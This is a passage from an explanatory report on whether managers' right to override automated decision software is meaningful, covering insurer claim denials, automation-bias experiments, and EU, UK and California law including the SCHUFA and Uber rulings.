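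Cigna's plans for one test show why it might not want to pay for that time. In 2014 the company considered adding a test of the nervous system to the PxDx list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 per denial. Former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim in the usual way, with a nurse and then a medical director, can cost a few hundred dollars. If so, reviewing these claims individually would have cost more than paying them.

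The saving therefore depended on very brief review. The same can happen with recruitment software if a firm counts the hours it expects to save and also promises that a manager will consider every applicant. Before adopting the clause, the firm should subtract the time proper review takes from the hours it expects to save and check whether any saving remains.

### Targets for speed and agreement

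Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they handled. One director rejected 121,000 claims in two months. A doctor who opened patient files would have looked less productive on this measure, though ProPublica does not report that Cigna punished slower doctors. As ProPublica describes it, the scorecard did not count the errors a doctor caught.

A target for agreement with the system restricts the override right more directly. Suppose a care coordinator has 50 patients and the software estimates that each will need 16 days, or 800 days in total. If the coordinator must stay within 1% of that total, the patients can have only eight extra days between them. One patient with a complication could use up all eight. To extend anyone else's stay and still meet the target, the coordinator would have to send another patient home early.

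A speed target discourages employees from looking at the evidence, and a target for agreeing with the software discourages them from acting on it. The results may look like weak and strong automation bias, respectively, but the employees may simply be doing what the firm rewards. Telling them to trust the software less would have little effect while the target stayed in place.

A minimum number of overrides would create the opposite problem. If the software got fewer than 5% of prices wrong, a head of pricing who had to change 5% of them would change some correct ones.

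### The duty to justify, and unequal blame

Many firms ask for a written reason when a manager overrides the software but not when the manager accepts its output. This makes overriding more work, and Beck and colleagues found that people let more errors through when correcting them takes extra work. The rule also means that only overrides leave a written explanation. If an auditor later asks about a bad decision, a manager who overrode the software has a signed explanation that the auditor can criticise, while a manager who followed it can cite the software's output.

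A short calculation shows how this affects a manager who cares only about personal consequences. Let *p* be the manager's estimate of the probability that the output is wrong. Following a wrong output brings blame *F*, and rejecting a right one brings blame *R*. Writing the justification costs *J*, whichever way the case turns out. The manager overrides if

*pF > (1 − p)R + J*

which is the same as

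*p > (R + J) / (R + F)*

The table gives this threshold for some invented values.

| Blame for following a wrong output, *F* | Blame for rejecting a right output, *R* | Cost of justifying, *J* | How sure the manager must be that the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 80% |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 90% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 20% |

A manager in the fourth row who is 85% sure that the software has made a mistake will still follow its output. If justifying an override is worse for the manager than being blamed for following a wrong output (*J* greater than *F*), the threshold rises above 100% and the manager never overrides.

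In hiring, *R* is likely to be larger than *F*, since colleagues notice a bad hire but seldom hear of a good applicant whom the firm turned away. How much larger probably differs a lot between firms.

A high threshold for overriding can also help. When the software is accurate, most weakly supported overrides are mistakes, and a duty to justify overrides may discourage those first. The vending-machine company's limit of two overrides probably worked in a similar way. But the blame a manager personally faces may bear little relation to the harm. A wrongly dismissed employee loses a livelihood, while the manager who approved the software's recommendation may never be blamed.

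### The moral crumple zone

When a serious error becomes public, the person in charge may also be blamed for not stopping it. In a 2019 article, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the moral and legal blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

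One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but an indicator light led the operators to believe it was closed. Many people later blamed the operators, who had acted on the information from the control room's instruments.

The clause "The department head has ultimate decision power" can put a manager in the same position. Suppose the hypothetical firm's appraisal software counts parental leave as absence, and the firm dismisses an employee because of the resulting low score. The firm can show that the department head signed, but the signature doesn't show whether the head had 60 appraisals to approve that afternoon or lacked an explanation of the score.

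A manager who approved the leave, had time to read the file and signed anyway had real control over the outcome and bears some of the blame. Elish's term applies only when blame exceeds control. To judge this fairly, the firm needs more than the signature: it needs to know what the manager could see and how long they had.

People who expect this kind of blame may start to override too much, as in the last row of the table, or they may keep following the system while collecting evidence that they were careful. Neither response helps them tell wrong outputs from right ones.

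### Green's case against relying on oversight

Ben Green made the broadest argument against such clauses in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He collected 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement.

Green argues that none of these approaches works reliably. An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by adding a person who approves everything. Discretion lets people override the algorithm, but they tend to do it badly. The policies that ask for meaningful involvement don't define it, and the measures they associate with it often don't help. For example, explanations of an algorithm's output can make people trust the algorithm more even when it is wrong.

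He thinks training and better design could help, but only up to a point. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making them.

His second objection is that oversight policies make flawed systems look acceptable. Austria's public employment service promoted its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics complained, it described the algorithm as only a "second opinion" that staff had to review. Green also describes a wrongful arrest in Detroit that followed a false match by facial recognition software. The companies behind the software and the city's police chief blamed the investigators, but the chief's department had chosen to use the system, which he acknowledged was wrong 96% of the time.

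Green proposes *institutional oversight* instead. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. Some uses would be banned outright. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much discretion the decision needs. A trustworthy algorithm could handle most of a decision that follows fixed rules, while people would decide alone if the algorithm is untrustworthy and the decision needs judgement.

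Developers would gather the evidence by testing how ordinary people use the algorithm in a laboratory, and then how practitioners use it. Agencies would keep monitoring it after adoption. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report before the algorithm went into use. Green models this requirement on a rule in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that city departments must get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

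### How far the argument applies to companies

Green notes that some of the 41 documents also cover organisations outside government, and that much of his analysis applies there too. His first objection needs some qualification for a retailer, because some overrides at Zalando raised profit and a general rule against them would have lost that benefit. Zalando could discover this because it can measure profit within weeks, whereas a court or a welfare office has no such simple measure. Companies have much the same difficulty with hiring and dismissal.

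The objection that oversight makes flawed systems look acceptable also applies, with little change, to companies. A firm can justify buying the software by its accuracy and answer a complaint by saying that a manager decides. It can do both without evidence that the manager catches errors. The 16 employers in the ICO's report show that a firm can do this without meaning to deceive anyone, because it may believe its own description.

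Much of Green's first stage would suit a company. Before adopting the recruitment software, the hypothetical firm could have some department heads use it on past applications for a few weeks and compare their decisions with those of heads who work without it. The firm could also decide how much to use software for each type of decision. Software could handle most routine price changes, which need little discretion, but the firm might keep it out of dismissals, which need a great deal.

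Public approval is harder to transfer, because applicants and patients don't elect a company's management. Internal committees, such as UnitedHealth's AI Review Board, might take on part of this role, but the people suing the company needed a court order to get documents about its review of nH Predict. Employees' representatives or a regulator would be more independent, though they may know less about the software.

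### Call screeners who rejected wrong scores

Green acknowledges important evidence on the other side. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where screeners decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. A program shows the screeners a score for the risk that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years.

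A technical fault fed the program wrong data for some calls, so screeners saw wrong scores. Researchers later worked out what the scores should have been. Screeners had changed their decisions after the county introduced the program, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The study covers real decisions by experienced staff, so it is more relevant to a company than many laboratory experiments. But a score counted as "wrong" only if it differed from what the program would have shown with correct data. The result therefore doesn't show that screeners could correct faults in the program's design, or that their decisions were better for the children. Errors from faulty data may also be easier to spot, because the score conflicts with records the screener can read.

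Several conditions probably helped. The screeners had their own information, because they knew what the caller had reported and could look at the family's records. They handled calls one at a time, while Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches. The county also trained its staff and said publicly that the program did not dictate their decisions. The study can't show which condition mattered most, but a department head who only glances at the red applicants lacks the first two.

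Allegheny County also required a written justification for overrides, as many companies do. Screeners may have overridden scores anyway because they had strong evidence that the scores were wrong. A screener might be 95% sure from the caller's report that a low score is wrong, and would then override it even at the 90% threshold in the table.

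## When does the law treat a human's final say as real?

Data protection law in the EU, the UK and California puts extra duties on companies whose software alone makes important decisions about people. Most of those duties don't apply if a human reviewer has real influence, so a company that says its managers make the final decision is in effect claiming to be free of them. The 16 employers that the ICO judged to be making solely automated decisions had therefore probably misread their legal position too.

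Courts and regulators judge whether a human's final say is real by looking at the reviewer's authority and knowledge, and at whether the reviewer actually considered the case. None of their tests measures the share of the software's errors that the reviewer catches, so a manager can pass them and still miss many of those errors.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The law's preamble gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without human intervention. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, held in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA, that the article amounts to a prohibition. A company can therefore break the rule even if nobody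 has objected.

A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Employers can seldom rely on consent, because a job applicant is hardly free to refuse. When a company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The person also has a right to meaningful information about the logic involved.

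Read literally, the word "solely" would let a company escape the article by having an employee click "confirm". Europe's data protection authorities rejected that reading in guidelines last revised in 2018. The guidelines treat a decision as fully automated unless human intervention is meaningful, as the legal scholar Metikoš explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023). The intervention must be more than symbolic and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, this person should also consider all the relevant data.

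A decision that passes this test falls outside Article 22, but the rest of the GDPR still applies. The firm must, for example, process personal data fairly and keep it accurate, so an appraisal score that counts parental leave as absence may be unlawful no matter who approves it.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The proposal kept the word "solely", so it left open the same question about what counts as human involvement.

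### When a score counts as the decision

Binns and Veale asked whether a decision is made when a score falls below a cut-off or when a person signs. The SCHUFA judgment partly answers this question.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. A woman called OQ in the judgment failed to get a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions, and a vendor of recruitment software could make a similar argument.

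The CJEU set out three conditions for Article 22: there must be a decision, automated processing alone must produce it, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The court read "decision" broadly, so that it can include the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated its scores automatically. On the third condition, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the court relied on the German court's finding that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. It concluded that the score is itself a decision under Article 22 when lenders draw "strongly" on it.

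The judges wanted to close the gap that would exist if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. The agency could avoid the rules by calling its score mere preparation. The applicant would have nobody to ask for an explanation, because the agency would not owe one and the bank generally would not know how the agency had reached the score.

The judgment makes the hypothetical firm's pattern of past decisions legally relevant. Suppose the firm buys scores from an outside agency, and 380 of 400 applicants fall below the cut-off. The department head may invite any of those 380 but invites two. A low score has then led to rejection in 99.5% of cases, which looks a lot like the banks' practice. The firm's clause gives the head the final say, but SCHUFA's customers had that too.

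Like an override rate, though, the 99.5% does not show whether the head was careful. The CJEU did not discuss what the banks' employees did before they refused a loan, and it set no percentage for "strongly", so it is hard to say how it would treat a careful head with that figure.

The judgment also concerned two separate organisations, each responsible for its own use of the data. If the firm runs the recruitment software itself, or a vendor runs it on the firm's instructions, the firm is generally responsible for both the score and the rejection. The gap that worried the court is then smaller, and it matters more whether the head's review was meaningful.

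### What the Amsterdam court wanted from Uber

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with that question on 4 April 2023, in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one of them, Uber had permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, describes Uber's procedure. Software first used dozens of rules to look for signs of fraud. Two members of a risk team then made the final decision, and under internal protocols they had to analyse facts and circumstances beyond the software's information.

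On paper, this is a stronger safeguard than the hypothetical clause. It has two reviewers instead of one, and a written duty to look beyond the output. The court nevertheless found that Uber had decided solely by automated means about three of the four drivers. Its reasons concerned evidence:

- Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the decisions.
- The court saw no sign that Uber had contacted these three drivers or given them a chance to put their side.
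- Uber had not made clear what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had, as TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports. They worked remotely, at an office in Kraków.

The court therefore found that the human review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Fountain Court, 2023). Fountain Court is a set of barristers' chambers, and one of its members had advised the drivers' lawyer.

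The fourth driver lost on this point. Uber said it had interviewed him before closing his account, which nobody disputed, and the court accepted that a person had probably intervened. An interview is good evidence that a person handled the case, and it can bring out facts the software lacks, but the interviewer may still have been unwilling to believe the driver.

In 2021, a lower court had accepted that Uber's employees made the decisions. The drivers had not contested Uber's account of its risk team, and Dutch civil procedure treats uncontested statements as proven, according to the legal blog EU Law Analysis (2021). The drivers challenged that account on appeal, and in 2023 the court found that Uber had not shown its remote team's review to be more than symbolic. The ruling doesn't establish that such review is always symbolic. Uber said afterwards that the court had failed to recognise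 its "robust processes" and that the case concerned a few drivers in very specific circumstances.

The Ola ruling stated the same standard. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a company must ensure that all monitoring of its decisions is meaningful and more than a token act.

### The 2026 fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers. Sterling, writing for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, described the fine as the second-largest so far under the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* cites as grounds Article 22 and Article 13, the latter of which requires companies to inform people about such decisions. The case concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. Uber has stopped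 the practices and appealed, and no court has yet given a final decision.

The Dutch regulator's objection differed from the appeal court's. The regulator found a "complete absence of human intervention" in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud and in both temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that received the drivers' original complaint. Uber denies ever automating permanent deactivations and calls the fine disproportionate. It says it deactivated 126 drivers across Europe for low ratings in 2021, according to Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία*, a Greek news report.

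The regulator found no reviewer at all, so the fine does not show how severely the regulator would punish a company whose reviewer approves everything. The fine is more relevant to companies whose software acts first and whose staff can intervene later. A driver loses income from the moment of the suspension, so the suspension is a significant decision even if an employee later lifts it. In the hypothetical firm, the same reasoning could apply to software that takes employees off the rota until a department head looks at their case. Under Article 22, review after a complaint is a safeguard for people subject to an automated decision, but the original decision still counts as automated.

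### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulator has put its standard into a definition. Section 7001(e) of the state's privacy regulations covers technology that replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A reviewer counts as involved only if the reviewer:

1. knows how to interpret and use the output to make the decision;
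2. reviews and analyses the output and any other information relevant to the decision; and
3. has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If any part is missing, the business is using automated decision-making technology. For significant decisions, which include hiring, pay, promotion and dismissal, it must tell people before using the technology, explain on request how it used it, and in many cases let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a person who has the authority to overturn the decision. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

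The second part addresses weak automation bias directly, because a manager who never consults the other evidence has not analysed it. Strong automation bias is harder to catch this way, because a manager who reads the CVs, doubts the score and follows it anyway may appear to meet all three conditions.

Meeting the conditions also does not guarantee good results. Most of the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study would probably have met them, but those with the 85%-accurate program seem to have missed about half of its errors.

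An earlier draft of the California rules also covered technology that substantially facilitates a human decision, for example when a person uses a score as a key factor. This resembled the SCHUFA approach, in which heavy reliance on a score is enough for the law to apply. The regulator dropped this provision before adopting the rules. Under the final text, a manager can rely heavily on the software as long as they also carry out the analysis.

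### Permission with safeguards in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since replaced it. Under rules in force since 5 February 2026, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things such as someone's performance at work. So a firm that uses an appraisal score compiled from attendance and customer ratings would have to examine the manager's contribution closely.

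British companies may now automate most significant decisions, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must tell people about the decision and let them give their views, get a human to intervene and contest the result. The government may also specify in regulations which kinds of human involvement count as meaningful.

The ICO's draft guidance on the new rules gives the example of a recruiter who considers every candidate's full file. This sets a high standard for a firm with 400 applicants, and a manager who glances at the applicants marked red does not meet it.

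These rules change what a company gains by claiming that a manager decides. In the EU, that claim may be the only thing that makes a rejection lawful. In the UK, an employer can usually admit that the software rejects people and offer them a review. That review is itself an override right and can fail for the same reasons as any other. If the reviewer only looks at the score again, the applicant gains little. But the applicant at least knows that software made the decision and can say what it got wrong, unlike the 380 people on the original reject pile.

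### The AI Act's two sets of duties

The EU's AI Act regulates the systems themselves and mentions automation bias by name. It classes some uses as high-risk, including filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, monitoring performance and supporting decisions on promotion and dismissal. Systems for these uses generally count as high-risk even if a person makes the final decision. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but never one that profiles people.

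Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. In proportion to the circumstances, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the article's term for the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.

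Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority", and give them the support they need. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works and keep its logs. The hypothetical firm would be the deployer of any recruitment software it buys. If it built its own appraisal software, it would also be the provider and would have both sets of duties.

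Companies do not yet have to meet these requirements. EU lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties for uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

The experiments suggest that awareness alone is not enough to prevent automation bias. Researchers had warned both Skitka's students and the professionals in Gaudeul and colleagues' study, but bad advice still influenced them. The competence, training and support that Article 26 requires might do more, but the Act does not specify how much time counts as support, or how a deployer would show that its overseers catch errors.

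Article 14 also mentions only one of the two ways people misuse advice, relying on it too much, and has no similar warning about rejecting correct outputs. A company could therefore train its managers only to distrust the software, and they could end up overriding more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones. The duty to help overseers interpret the output correctly gives a company some reason to work on both problems.

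### Protection for the person who overrides

The Platform Work Directive, a 2024 EU law on companies such as Uber that organise work through an app, requires these companies to employ enough people to oversee their automated systems. These people must have the competence, training and authority to do the job, including the authority to override automated decisions. The directive also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work.

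This addresses the unequal blame in the earlier calculation. In the case where a manager had to be 90% sure the software was wrong before overriding it, removing all blame for rejecting a correct output would lower that threshold to 50%. In practice, a superior can show displeasure in ways that are hard to prove, so the effect would probably be smaller.

The directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Workers can ask for an explanation and a review, and platforms must evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. EU countries have until 2 December 2026 to put these rules into national law. The hypothetical retailer is not a labour platform, so the directive would not protect its department heads.

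### The clause under each test

The firm's rule reads, "The department head has ultimate decision power." The table applies each test to that sentence, assuming each law covers the firm.

| Test | What the clause provides | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | Authority to change the decision | Competence, and actual consideration of the relevant data |
| SCHUFA | Nothing that settles the matter | Evidence that a low score does not lead to rejection in almost every case |
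| Amsterdam rulings | A named decision-maker | An account of how the head influenced the particular decision, and of the head's qualifications |
| California | The third part, authority | Knowledge of how to interpret the output, and analysis of it with other information |
| UK | Authority to change the decision | Meaningful involvement in the individual case |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Authority | Competence, training and support |
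| Platform Work Directive | Authority to override | Training, enough staff, and protection from reprisals |

Authority is the only element the clause supplies nearly everywhere, and it can be weaker than it looks. A manager who may remove names from the shortlist but not add any has no authority to correct the software's wrongful rejections. A target for agreeing with the software, like the one naviHealth reportedly set, leaves the formal right to override in place but discourages its use. A Californian court might reasonably doubt whether a manager with such a target can change a decision based on their own analysis.

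The firm could supply the missing elements in its practice without changing the clause. A court would then need evidence of that practice, such as records of what the head opened, how long the review took and why some decisions changed. Uber had instructed its reviewers in its protocols to look at other facts, but the court still wanted to know how they had done so.

### Does the exemption reward a nominal reviewer?

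Green objects that an agency can avoid these laws by adding a person who approves everything. This objection is partly about the cost of staff time. Suppose the hypothetical firm rejects 380 applicants. Reading each application for two minutes would take almost 13 hours, while signing the whole list takes one minute. If both count as human involvement, the firm gets the same legal benefit either way, so it has a strong financial incentive to just sign the list. Its applicants would then lose the safeguards even though no one had reviewed their applications.

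The exemption can also make it harder for people to get evidence about how a decision was made. The Amsterdam court held that people have a right to an explanation of the logic only when a decision falls under Article 22. Metikoš criticises this reading because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. He prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for such information about a decision that was not fully automated. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, applicants need to show that nobody really reviewed their case before they can demand an explanation, but the company holds the facts about the review.

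Regulators reply that the exemption does not cover nominal reviewers, because the test is what happens in practice. Some evidence supports them. The Amsterdam court disregarded Uber's two reviewers, and the ICO looked beyond the manager's final click when it examined recruitment tools. The court also expected Uber to explain its review, which helps drivers who have no access to the company's records.

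This answers the objection in principle, but a test based on practice works only if somebody checks the practice. More than 170 French drivers complained in 2020, with the support of a human rights organisation. The fine came in 2026, and Uber's appeal is still undecided. A single rejected applicant will seldom suspect that the reviewer merely signed the decision, let alone sue. Until there is a complaint or an investigation, outsiders cannot tell whether a firm's reviewer has a real say.

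The AI Act reduces the incentive more directly, because its duties apply to high-risk software whether or not a manager has the final say. Article 86 also gives people a right to have the software's role explained when a deployer bases a significant decision on it. Metikoš had criticised the original proposal for lacking such a right. A company gains much less from a nominal reviewer under the Act, but it must still decide how much real oversight to pay for.

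### Prices and other decisions outside these laws

These rules do not cover most of the hypothetical firm's pricing. Repricing a heater does not involve evaluating any particular person, and the AI Act does not list ordinary retail pricing as high-risk. The same is true of restocking a vending machine or choosing a clearance discount. The managers at Zalando and Zara, who overrode thousands of prices, faced hardly any legal rules about how carefully they should do it. A firm has its own reason to make sure overrides are done well, because it bears most of the losses from bad ones.

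The legal position changes when a price depends on who the customer is. Under the European authorities' guidelines, personalised prices could have a significant effect if they are high enough to shut someone out of a product or service. The AI Act treats the pricing of life and health insurance for individuals as high-risk. A 5% difference in the price of boots is unlikely to qualify under either.

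Uber's software sets what a driver earns for each ride. The Amsterdam court found that this system "taken as a whole, affects the drivers to a considerable extent", as TaxiPoint reports. Each fare is trivial on its own, but the software sets a new one for every passenger, and together they determine the driver's income. In *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, a collective claim recorded by Rechtspraak, a drivers' foundation argues that automated pay-setting and ride allocation both breach Article 22. These are allegations so far. If the foundation wins, Uber would need one of the article's exceptions or a different way of setting pay, because human review of each fare would hardly be practical.

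## What makes an override right work?

Researchers have tested several ways to help people notice a system's errors, including accountability, warnings, training, explanations and a second reviewer. Some of these made people check more, but few made them catch more errors. A company that relies on an override right therefore has to measure how many errors its managers catch.

### Accountability for accuracy

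In a flight-simulator experiment from 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick held students accountable for different aspects of their work. Students accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

People need to know beforehand that they will have to justify a decision, so that they have a reason to look at the evidence first. *Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) also cites older research in which people performed better when they were held accountable for how they reached a decision, but not when they were held accountable for its outcome. On this evidence, the hypothetical firm should ask department heads what they read before they approved a shortlist, rather than judge them by how the new employee performs. A scorecard that counts cases per month, like Cigna's, holds reviewers accountable for speed instead.

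Accountability did not help in every study. *Automation bias*, the study of pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues behind the usual definition of the term, found that holding pilots accountable made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable anyway did check the automation more, but conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those the researchers held accountable.

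### Warnings, reminders and training

A firm can warn its managers about errors at almost no cost. Kupfer and colleagues tested such a warning with 93 participants, mostly psychology students, who played HR professionals. For each of two jobs, they picked the best five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated all ten. The researchers planted three errors in each set of ten. The dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated a third because it did not recognise the academic title "Magister". Participants could find these errors only by opening the applicants' details.

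One group received basic instructions. Another also read that similar systems make errors and that its members should check all relevant information. A third read that the GDPR made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to answer questions about their reasons.

The group with the error warning checked more, opening about 15 pages of detailed information on average for the first job, compared with about 8 in the basic group. But they did not choose more suitable applicants, and every group got slightly more than four out of five right. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking or choices.

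Participants who had read the error warning also rated their own decisions more highly than the basic group did. A firm that evaluated its training by asking managers how well they now decide could therefore overestimate how much the training helped. The task was easy, which left little room for improvement, and participants who looked at more details tended to choose better. Warnings might help more where errors are harder to find, but this experiment can't show that.

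Explaining automation bias to people worked better than telling them to check. In a second experiment in her NASA report, Skitka had 144 students fly simulated missions with an aid that gave six wrong instructions and missed six events. Some students learned that they *could* verify the aid's instructions, and others that they *must*. A third group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them.

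| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Could verify | 3.84 |
| Must verify | 3.31 |
| Must verify, with an explanation of the errors | 2.59 |

Only the explanation made a significant difference, but students who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. Showing the word "Verify" next to each instruction had no effect. None of the measures reduced errors of omission, probably because a missing warning, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people nothing to check.

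Training can also let people experience a system's failures. Kupfer and colleagues describe earlier studies in which participants practised controlling an industrial process with a faulty aid and later relied on it less. Less reliance helps only if people can tell which outputs to doubt. A firm that trains its heads of pricing on the system's past mistakes should also include correct prices and give feedback on both, or it may only teach them to override more often.

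### Judging the case before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they accept advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested it in an influential 2021 study, in which participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. Some had to decide before they saw its advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. However, participants tended to like a design less the more it reduced overreliance.

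Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on a medical task in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. In their study, 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's recommendation before hearing each recording. The others first made their own classification and could then revise it.

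The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then lowered its accuracy over four blocks of ten recordings, to 90%, 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the first block the physicians were right about 81% of the time, so they would have done better by always following the AI. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, they were right about 58% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, this was also their catch rate, the share of the AI's errors they overrode.

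Judging before seeing the advice did not help overall. In the last block, physicians who judged first caught 52% of the errors, while those who saw the advice first caught 65%. Each group had only 24 people, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

The physicians' unassisted accuracy stayed about the same, but by the last block their final answers were worse than the ones they gave before seeing the AI's recommendation. Some of them must have changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing it, which resembles strong automation bias. Their confidence in their own diagnoses also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure may have led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system.

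After the experiment, only six of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed. The setting differed from a clinic because the physicians knew little about the patient beyond age group and sex, and the AI deteriorated within minutes. In the last block, the sound and the picture also came from different recordings, so the result may partly reflect that mismatch.

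These results conflict, so a company should not expect judging first to protect it against automation bias. The practice may still be worthwhile. It may help people keep their skills, as Schlicker and colleagues point out, and it gives the company a record of what its managers thought before the software influenced them.

### Explanations and confidence scores

An explanation can help a manager if it makes the output easier to check. If the appraisal software gives only "attendance" as the reason for an employee's low score, the department head learns little. If it lists the 15 days it counted as absence, the head can compare them with the leave records and find any mistakes.

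An explanation can also make a wrong output more convincing. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) reports that, in the experiment with clinicians and fictitious psychiatric patients that Barot describes, wrong recommendations were especially harmful when they came with explanations that were easy to understand but limited. The EDPS also cites a 2021 study by Bansal and others in which explanations increased overreliance, and a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and others that suggests they can reduce it. In the 2023 study, people valued explanations most when the task was difficult, the explanation was simple and they could earn money for doing well.

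Confidence scores also have a mixed record. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people managed uninhabited vehicles with an automated adviser. Showing them the adviser's confidence score did not help them use its advice more accurately, though greater transparency about the advice did. In some earlier experiments, graded alarms helped people who were doing another task at the same time. A score may therefore be more useful to a busy manager who has to choose which cases to check.

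Replacing one overall score with several partial ones may not change much either. Kupfer and colleagues showed some participants a single matching score and others separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. The two groups chose equally well. Those with the single score spent less time on the overview page but checked the details about as much as the others.

### A second reviewer

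A second person might catch what the first one misses. To test this, Skitka had some of the students in the 144-person experiment work in pairs. The pairs made as many errors as students working alone. But both members of a pair relied on the same automated aid, and the one acting as co-pilot also had to solve multiplication problems. The experiment was therefore a poor test of whether two people catch more errors when they review separately and have time for the task.

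The EDPS distinguishes two ways of organising a second review. In a sequential review, the second person checks the first person's decision and may be influenced by it. In a parallel review, each judges the case without knowing what the other decided.

Even with independent reviewers, the result depends on how the firm combines their views. Suppose the pricing software gets 50 of 1,000 prices wrong, and each reviewer catches half of the wrong prices but rejects 10% of the right ones. Assume that the reviewers' mistakes are independent and that every wrong price they catch is corrected.

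| Who can override | Errors caught | Right prices spoiled | Wrong prices in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| One reviewer | 25 | 95 | 120 |
| Either of two reviewers | 37.5 | 180.5 | 193 |
| Two reviewers, only if both agree | 12.5 | 9.5 | 47 |

For routine prices, the firm does best if it requires both reviewers to agree before overriding a decision, although they then catch only a quarter of the errors. For dismissals, it might prefer to let either reviewer stop the process, because a wrongful dismissal does much more harm than a delay. If both reviewers tend to overlook the same errors, a second review adds little under any rule.

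### What the regulators advise

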